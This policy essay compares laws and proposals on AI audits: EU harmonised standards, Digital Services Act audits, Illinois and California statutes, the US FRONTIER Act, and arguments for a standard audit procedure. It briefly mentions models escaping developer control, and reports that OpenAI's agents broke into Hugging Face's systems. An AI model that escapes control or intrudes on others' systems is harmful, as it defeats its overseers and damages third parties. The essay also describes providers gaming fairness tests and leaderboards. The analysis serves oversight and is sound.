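The amendment also loosened the rules on method in one respect. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. To give providers more flexibility, the European Union dropped the compulsory template and asked the Commission to issue guidance with a voluntary one by September 2027. Legislators blamed the delay in the same amendment on a lack of common specifications, yet they removed a common template. These decisions are compatible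 if providers needed help rather than compulsion, which seems to be how the legislators saw it.

### Who writes the standards?

If the standards come to supply the metrics, the people who write them will make decisions that are partly ethical. Given the conflict that Chouldechova proved, choosing between equal error rates and equal predictive value in a standard on bias would mean choosing whom to protect. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in her opening letter that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

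Her inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group objected that outsiders cannot learn which companies or interests the members of JTC 21 represent, that the minutes are secret, and that large technology companies dominate the committee. It wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including a requirement to publish members' affiliations and consultants' clients.

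Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about the makeup of the membership. The Observatory counted 143 members, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, and classed 55 per cent as representing companies or consultancies, 16 per cent as academics and 9 per cent as civil society. The Commission, which holds no official figures, cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The results may differ because of who answered the questionnaire, or because consultants can call themselves independent. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the questionnaire results and membership list are on a platform that requires a login, and the list omits professional affiliations.

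Counting members is a crude way to measure influence. Trade union, consumer and small-business organisations take part in JTC 21 with EU funding, and the small-business body leads the working group that produced EN 18286. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that may comment on drafts, including the network of European equality bodies. However, the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. A company that can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years has an advantage over them.

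The Commission defended industry's place on the committee, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It rejected applying the expert-group rules because they require members to declare no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI provider. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards. Seven are registered as observers. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it.

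This is a good reason to let providers take part but a poor reason to keep their identities private, because a committee can admit an engineer from a large AI company and also publish who employs them. The Commission's other reason is that CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their documents and earn part of their income by selling standards. That might justify keeping drafts off the internet, but publishing a list of members' employers seems unlikely to reduce sales.

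The standards also cost money to read. The German standards body DIN (2026) offered the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. A software company can easily afford that, but a rejected applicant who wanted to know what the hiring tool's provider should have done would have to buy several documents. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure. The Commission says this applies only to standards that have been cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited there in October 2026, but drafts, which the public might still influence, remain outside the ruling.

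The pressure to finish has also shortened the process. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of the national standards bodies. According to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC allowed the delayed AI standards in October 2025 to skip the vote if the enquiry's result was positive. A step like this may have been necessary to meet the deadline, but it removes one of the later chances to object.

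Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, though the request is not binding.

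The Commission told her in February that CEN and CENELEC were private organisations and their internal rules were their own affair. By October 2026, however, it had proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one, which governs its relationship with them. The industry group OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). Parliament and the member states could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish who sits on their committees and who those people work for.

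## Laws that require an outside auditor

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool checks its own compliance. Other laws and bills provide for outside auditors, though mostly for different systems. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires yearly outside audits of the largest platforms. From 2028, Illinois will require the same of companies that develop the most capable AI models. California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one, and a bill in the US Congress would have the federal government license some AI auditors.

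None of these measures sets a pass mark for an AI system. They differ mainly in who decides how the auditor works:

| Law or bill | Who must have an audit | Who may carry it out | Who decides the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, in force | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent organisation that the platform hires | The European Commission, in a regulation |
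| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers of the most capable models with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party that the developer hires | The auditor, who must disclose it |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Nobody | A registered auditor | The auditor, following recognised standards if suitable ones exist |
| California SB 813, rules due by 2028 | Nobody | An IVO | The IVO, which proposes its methods when it applies |
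| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Developers above certain sizes | An independent third party, plus an IVO for the largest developers | The auditor; for the largest developers, the IVO within federal minimum requirements |

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside AI auditor that a government designates or licenses. Only the two California laws could apply to an audit of the hiring tool, and neither requires one.

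### The Digital Services Act prescribes the procedure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their services pose to society. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. As the law firm Cooley points out, the Act is not specific to AI. But platforms use AI for much of what the auditor has to examine, such as removing illegal posts and choosing what each user sees. The Act's rules on conflicts of interest include a ban on fees that depend on the result, but the platform still chooses its auditor.

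The European Commission set out the procedure in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, a binding set of detailed rules. The auditor starts with an audit risk analysis for each of the platform's duties. Audit risk is the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, and it has three components. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform would break the duty if it had no controls. Control risk is the chance that its controls would fail to prevent or catch the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Financial auditors, who developed the idea, often multiply the three:

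audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the duty is to give users a reason when the platform removes their posts, and the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent. The platform removes many posts, so the auditor puts the inherent risk at 80 per cent. The platform's controls look fairly good, so the auditor puts the control risk at 50 per cent. The detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more at that detection risk, the auditor needs to check 41 removals and find no failures, because 0.95^41 is about 0.122. An auditor who set both the inherent risk and the control risk at 100 per cent would need 59, the same number as in the earlier audit of training batches.

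The regulation requires this analysis but does not set the percentages. Another auditor could follow the same prescribed procedure, put the inherent risk at 20 per cent, and need 14 clean records.

The auditor then examines the platform's internal controls, analyses its data and runs tests, which can cover algorithmic systems. On a video platform, for instance, the auditor could open accounts for invented 14-year-olds and record what the system recommends to them. The evidence must support a "reasonable level of assurance", which is high but not absolute. Financial auditors also offer limited assurance, a weaker kind in which they report only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

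For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The overall opinion uses the same three grades, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform that fails one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails all of them, so anyone comparing platforms needs the conclusions on each duty. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends improvements. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out or why it will not.

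How consistent this makes audits depends on the duty being audited. Two auditors should agree on whether a platform publishes a searchable archive of its advertisements. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to children, and an auditor cannot determine how much remaining harm is reasonable by following a sequence of steps.

### Illinois requires an audit and leaves the method open

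Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly supported it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

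The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected 100,000 women would not meet this definition. If the tool's provider rents a language model from one of these developers, the hospital will not learn from an Illinois audit of that developer whether the tool scores men and women alike.

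Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The auditor checks whether the developer has met this duty and related ones, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model.

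The developer therefore writes much of the standard for its own audit. Suppose it promises in its framework to withhold any model that makes novices 50 per cent more likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task. The auditor can check whether the company ran the experiment and kept its promise, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 50 per cent is too high. A competitor that set its limit at 20 per cent and kept to it would get the same clean result.

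The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to make the framework work
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
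- the method of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

The law regulates the audit method by requiring the report to describe it. Its only instruction on how to conduct audits is that they must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that the Act does not define. American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" for their profession's rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules cover planning, evidence and record-keeping in detail, but they don't cover how to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

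AI has no equivalent, so Illinois has in effect told auditors to follow accepted standards when the field has none yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. It reports that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

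This gap matters little for part of the work. An auditor checking whether managers held the safety review promised in the framework can use the same techniques as for the hiring tool's batch policy, such as sampling records and tracing one case through the company. The gap is more serious for technical questions, such as whether an experiment with 20 novices was large enough to support the developer's conclusion. It also allows auditors to put in very different amounts of effort. One might examine the records of every model released that year while another interviews six managers, and both could report substantial compliance.

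A reader could spot that difference in the description of the method, unless the developer had redacted it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, and the developer may redact the version they ask to see. If a developer redacted most of the description of the method, readers would see little more than the auditor's verdict.

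The Act gives the auditor wider access, covering all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. In return, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions protect real secrets, but they are hard to reconcile with the reference to auditing standards, because accountants' standards require auditors to document the evidence for their conclusions. If an auditor could not keep notes on a safety experiment, a second auditor would struggle to check the work.

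Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company required to have an audit, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so a developer probably has more to fear from a published report of serious deviations than from the penalty.

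### California starts with the auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The laws set requirements for auditors but do not require any company to commission an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls them "new audit requirements".

California legislators first tried to require audits before setting rules for auditors. Earlier versions of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, and SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, required independent audits, but the final laws did not. To explain why, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned to a letter in which business groups opposing AB 1405 objected that AI auditing lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and people to do the work. The committee inferred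 that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to hold auditors accountable.

AB 1405 deals with the first of these. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. These audits are not limited to the most capable models. A firm that checked whether the hiring tool's provider had adequate controls against discrimination under Californian law would probably have to register.

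A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards suited to the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". California thus acknowledged that such standards may not exist, which Illinois did not. The auditor must also give the client a report that includes the scope, the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for each deficiency, and the limits of the audit, such as gaps in access. The duty to state limits is useful because it would expose an auditor who interviewed six managers and never saw a test result. But the report goes to the client, which does not have to publish it, so the hospital would have to ask the provider for a copy.

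Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects. They therefore already have a procedure for the parts of an AI audit that resemble their usual work.

The California Legislature's *AB 1405*, an analysis of the 2025 version, reports that the state's Board of Accountancy warned the bill would probably create inconsistencies in who performs the audits and how they complete them. The final law does more to regulate who performs audits than how. It still requires auditors to register, and it adds rules on competence and a power to remove auditors from the register. But legislators loosened the text on method. An earlier version would have made auditors file a description of their protocols detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether they followed recognised standards, and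 documents supporting any claims of accuracy. Under the final version, they file references to whatever standards they apply and a description of the basis for such claims, and may redact trade secrets. A provider looking for an auditor could learn from the register that a firm uses an ISO standard, but perhaps not how many records it samples.

### How SB 813 lost its standards

Under the July 2026 version of SB 813, a new state commission would have published two tiers of audit standards. A minimum compliance standard would have given criteria for deciding whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and an advanced safety standard would have given criteria for deciding whether it substantially exceeded them. For the hiring tool, a minimum standard might have specified how to test for unlawful discrimination, and an advanced one might have added tests for harms that the law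 does not forbid.

By the time the governor signed the bill ten weeks later, the commission and both tiers had gone:

| | July 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new commission of seven members | The existing Government Operations Agency |
| Standards | The commission writes minimum and advanced standards | The agency considers existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs |
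| Who qualifies as an IVO | An auditor able to tell whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum | An auditor with expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying metrics and methods for doing so |
| How an IVO works | It applies the advanced standard | It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods |

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had defended the commission as a way to avoid writing technical requirements into a statute, where they could become obsolete before they took effect. A standing body could update them. Opponents objected to the commission as much as to the idea of standards. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that it was unclear whether the standards would be advice or, in practice, regulation.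 TechNet, a trade association, objected that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own frameworks, so developers might face several incompatible sets of "best practices".

In response to the first complaint, the committee suggested that the commission use working groups. The final law removes the commission but keeps the working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency convenes them and reports their findings to the legislature. Removing the commission met most of the opponents' objections, but the legislative record to July does not show whether legislators removed it for that reason. Cost or the wish to use an existing agency could also explain the change.

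The final text of SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what IVOs must include in their applications, what criteria they must meet and when to suspend them. Each applicant must set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. A designated IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods, and may again redact secrets.

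The agency can reject an applicant with poor methods, but it does not have to make applicants use consistent methods. Suppose one IVO proposes to judge hiring tools by the impact ratio at each employer, and another by paired applications that differ only in the name. The agency could designate both, since both methods are defensible. The tool that marks down career breaks might fail with the first IVO and pass with the second, and the provider could choose between them. California would have approved both auditors as competent without deciding what makes a hiring tool safe or fair.

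Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presents this as a strength. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have some reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done in accordance with "a standard identified under this chapter" counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That wording made more sense when a commission was going to publish standards. The agency now only has to "identify and consider" existing ones while it writes criteria for auditors, so a court may have to work out which standards qualify.

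### Congress considers licensed auditors

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the director of a federal centre for AI standards would license and oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance with the law and assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

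The second task is the important difference from Illinois because it requires the auditor to decide whether the developer's promise was good enough. An auditor who checks only compliance can pass a developer that keeps a weak promise.

The proposal's successor is the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, its sponsors drew from the larger draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and the date of its introduction as 23 July. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates the two tasks and assigns them by the size of the developer:

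| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the past three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment by a licensed IVO of whether its safeguards are adequate | No | Yes, with a report at least every six months |

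The spending test would cover companies that the Illinois law does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on training models and earned only $100 million would need a compliance audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law. The bill would also increase the potential penalties, since each day of a violation of the audit and transparency rules would count separately towards fines of up to $1 million.

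The compliance audit is nearly identical to the Illinois one, including the contents of the report. However, its drafters replaced "generally accepted auditing standards" with "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which is looser and perhaps more accurate. An under secretary at the Department of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, making it harder to write an empty one.

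In the adequacy assessment, the bill treats a developer's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The bill has no formula, but one natural reading is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and might, despite its safeguards, cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguards are acceptable if the chance of the disaster is 1 per cent, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but not if the chance is 3 per cent, which makes it $30 billion. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1 or 3 per cent, since there is no record of similar disasters from which to estimate it.

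The draft leaves that difficulty to the IVOs, much as California did. An applicant for a licence would submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, along with a plan for keeping them up to date. But the federal government would have more control than California has. The under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence, and could consult panels of experts. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments. An IVO would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have an unwelcome finding softened before the government saw it.

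An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. To keep the licence, it would have to show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give the IVO a reason to be strict even though the developer hires it. It might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness in their reports, in case one later mattered.

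Anthropic published its own proposal in June 2026. Two years earlier, it had expected the law to require third-party testing but thought it was not obvious what standards would be appropriate. In an essay accompanying the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. He wanted qualified third parties to test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

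Anthropic's framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, would give an independent evaluator the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the quality of the developer's analysis, whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, and any disagreements with the main claims. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely. In Illinois, the developer instead publishes the auditor's report after making its own redactions. Anthropic's version gives readers a better check on redactions, because someone who has read the redacted passages reports whether the developer had good reason to remove them. The framework leaves the choice of tests largely open, and proposes that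 the government develop standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system.

These federal proposals, like the Illinois law, apply to the developers of the most capable models. None would require an outside check on the software that scores applicants for jobs or loans.

Congress had passed none of these bills by October 2026. In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump,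 while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress passes a law with audit requirements at least as strict as those in Illinois, and Illinois designates it, developers may comply with the federal law instead of the state's. Any failure to meet the federal requirements will then count as a violation in Illinois.

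## The argument for mandating a standard audit

New York City fixes the metric for audits of hiring tools but leaves much of the procedure open. Advocates of standard audits want the law to fix the procedure too, for each kind of high-risk system. Their argument has five premises:

1. Providers who choose their own audit method can choose one that flatters their system.
2. Buyers, regulators and affected people cannot detect this from the published result.
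3. A common procedure would make results comparable and bad audits visible.
4. Providers will not adopt a common procedure voluntarily.
5. The gain from requiring one exceeds the cost.

The first three premises support a common procedure, but only the fourth supports making it compulsory. A hospital that accepted the first three might write the procedure into its contract with the provider.

### Premise 1: choosing a flattering method

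Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, examined how much an evaluator can change a model's fairness score without changing the model or the metric. They trained models on US census data to predict which low-income people have public health insurance. Their metric is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. It ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair).

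They then varied three choices about the evaluation. An evaluator can compare each racial group separately or combine the minorities, can keep certain small groups or drop them, and can test the model on everyone or on one of six narrower populations, such as the residents of Los Angeles. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate a single model. Simson and colleagues found that such choices can produce vastly different scores, so a provider could try all 28 and publish the best score.

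This shows only what a dishonest provider could do, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found large AI developers doing something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they have a reason to criticise it. But their evidence is extensive. It covers 2 million of these comparisons, and they entered private versions of their own to see how much a developer gains by picking the best.

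The same trick that works on a leaderboard would work in an audit of the hiring tool. Suppose the tool's true impact ratio for women is 0.75, the pass mark is 0.8, and ratios from random samples of applicants have a standard error of 0.05. The tool would pass a single test about 16 per cent of the time. If the provider draws ten samples and reports the best, the chance of reporting a pass without falsifying any number is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82 per cent.

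Providers can also limit what the auditor looks at. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes an audit that the hiring software company HireVue commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. ORCAA concluded that the product met a legal standard for non-discrimination, but it had examined only the documents for one of HireVue's assessments, not the models that were more likely to be biased.

The first premise is therefore well supported, although nobody knows how often providers do this in audits that a law requires.

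### Premise 2: what readers can see

Visitors to Chatbot Arena saw a score for each public model but could not tell how many private versions the developer had tried. Readers of ORCAA's audit of HireVue were slightly better off, because ORCAA admitted in the report that the audit wasn't representative of the company's models. But a nondisclosure agreement covered the full findings, so ORCAA could not answer critics who called the narrow scope misleading.

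An opponent of standard audits could reply that the law should require providers to describe their method, as Illinois will, rather than prescribe one. If the hiring tool's report stated that the ratio of 0.87 came from two employers' applicants, the hospital's purchasing manager could ask for the hospital's own figure. That would help with the tests the provider chose to report, but it would not reveal nine other samples the provider had discarded. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing data across audits invalidates basic statistical guarantees, and that using fresh data each time does not by itself control the overall rate of false findings. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the provider ran.

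Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which scientists use to guard against bias. Like Bogen, they want the auditor to settle the main choices before seeing any results. Pre-registration also puts those choices on record, so others could check them. The hiring tool's auditor might send a regulator a written plan, then run the test and publish the result beside the plan.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope during the work, because important problems may appear only then. The two recommendations are compatible if auditors label the extra tests as unplanned. An auditor who happened to notice the penalty for career breaks could still investigate and report it, and readers would know that the finding needed confirming with new data.

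Pre-registration prevents a provider from choosing the method after seeing the results, but not from choosing a flattering method in advance. For example, the provider could register a plan to pool the hospital's applicants with the supermarket's. A regulator could reject the plan, but to do so consistently it would need a general rule for when pooling is acceptable, which would be part of a standard. Disclosure and pre-registration together would solve a large part of the problem in the second premise, but providers could still choose flattering methods in advance, and this is the best reason for a common procedure.

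### Premise 3: comparable is not the same as accurate

If every auditor of hiring tools had to calculate the impact ratio for each employer, over the same period and at the employer's real cut-off score, a purchasing manager could compare two tools directly. Brundage and colleagues add that consistent methods make it easier to supervise auditors.

But a standard test can lead every auditor to the same wrong conclusion. Suppose the standard audit uses paired applications that differ only in the name. Tool A takes one point off applications with a woman's name and ignores career breaks. Tool B ignores names but takes six points off anyone who has had a career break. If 40 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have had one, Tool B takes an average of 1.8 points more off women's applications than men's (6 × 0.40 − 6 × 0.10). Every auditor who follows the procedure will find Tool B fairer,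 even though its average gap between men and women is larger. The test would have ranked the tools correctly if it had underestimated the gap by the same amount for both.

A shared test also gives providers a target. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, and they attribute such gains to learning the test rather than to better models. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, similarly expect that if reducing bias costs money, companies will aim to finish just inside any numerical limit on it. To provide some protection against learning the test, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies promise not to train on the test material and that auditors plant recognisable dummy data in it to detect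 broken promises.

Auditors who follow identical steps may still get different answers. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studies audits that recommend one of several techniques for making a model fairer. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets a computer's random choices, changed the recommendation 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 32.9 per cent for hiding 60 per cent of the demographic labels at random. Some of these changes may have been between techniques that scored almost equally, but a standard would still have to specify how many times to repeat a test and what to conclude if the answers differ. *Same Model, Different People* cites related work by Ganesh and colleagues, who found that fairness metrics varied substantially when developers retrained the same kind of model.

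Advocates can reply that a shared mistake is easier to find and correct than many private ones. Many researchers used ProPublica's COMPAS data, so when one person found an error in it, the discovery was useful to all of them. However, finding the error took three years, and correcting a legal standard could take longer.

The claim that bad audits become visible also holds only if somebody checks them. Gujarat's pollution auditors already followed a standard procedure, and only the back-checks revealed how many of their readings were false. With a checker in place, the premise is sound for comparability but gives no assurance of accuracy.

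### The analogy with company accounts

Advocates of compulsory AI audits often cite company accounts, where the law requires an audit and auditors follow common standards. After the stock market crash of 1929, the US Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that led to compulsory audited accounts for companies with publicly traded shares and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to oversee the market.

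These laws did not set out the auditor's procedure. In 1938 investigators discovered that managers of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of inventory and customers' debts. The auditors had checked the company's papers but had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers, since normal practice didn't require either. The accountants' professional body made both steps standard the following year. The fraud worked because of a gap in the audit method, even though auditors and investors had always agreed on the unit of measurement, which was dollars.

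The profession continued to write its own auditing standards until after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB. As Farley and Lansang explain, the PCAOB registers, reviews and investigates the firms that audit public companies. Its staff regularly examine auditors' work for deficiencies, such as conclusions without enough evidence. The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports, and adds criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months.

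This part of the analogy best supports the third premise. If a standard required auditors of hiring tools to sample 59 training batches, and one auditor sampled 20, an inspector could prove that the audit was deficient. Without a standard, the inspector could only say that 20 seemed too few.

Standards and inspections have not ended accounting scandals. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. They add that even after the 2002 reforms, auditors have struggled with conflicts of interest and have focused on procedure in ways that can lead them to miss larger problems.

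Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, two weeks after KPMG signed a clean audit report. Accounting rules let banks value bonds they intend to hold to maturity at roughly what they paid for them, and the bank disclosed their much lower market value in the notes to its accounts. Its main figures were comparable with other banks', but they still gave many readers a false sense of security.

Farley and Lansang concede that regulation through auditing is imperfect, but call it better than nothing and sometimes "game-changing". That seems fair for company accounts, but whether it also applies to AI depends mainly on the units.

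A financial auditor who finds $2 million missing from one account and $3 million from another can add them, compare the total with the company's profits, and decide whether the error is material, meaning large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. An auditor of the hiring tool might find that women score four points lower, that the tool rejected all eight applicants who use wheelchairs, and that a fault exposed 3,000 people's CVs. These findings have no common unit, so the auditor can't add them up. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI auditors don't yet agree even on how large a change in a system should trigger a new certificate.

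Manheim and colleagues point out that a company whose debts exceed its assets can still pass a financial audit if its accounts report this honestly. By analogy, a law mandating a standard audit would require the hiring tool's provider to report the tool's impact ratios correctly, even if they are bad. Requiring the ratios to meet a minimum would need a further argument.

Financial accounts also cover a year that has ended, whereas a provider may update its AI tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an AI auditor's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

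The lack of a unit of measurement is a serious objection to a single standard audit for all high-risk AI, but a less serious one to an audit that covers only one use, such as hiring. Accountants argued for decades about what counts as income, and auditors of hiring tools could likewise come to agree on what "selected" means. They already have a candidate unit in the impact ratio, although it has faults.

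### Premise 4: would providers do it without a law?

Companies sometimes check their systems without being forced to. Farley and Lansang recount that in 2015 an internal review at Amazon stopped the company from deploying a CV-screening tool that discriminated against women. Markets can also create demand for outside checks. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that companies pay for certification when customers avoid untested products. Many large American companies also hired auditors before the laws of the 1930s, because investors wanted accounts they could trust.

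In the last two cases, the people who wanted the check could take their money elsewhere. A job applicant doesn't buy the hiring tool and usually can't avoid it. The employer buys it but may prefer not to know about its faults. ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, has said that companies' lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if she finds a problem they can't fix. She called this the most common reason companies don't hire her. The public learned about Amazon's tool from a Reuters report in 2018.

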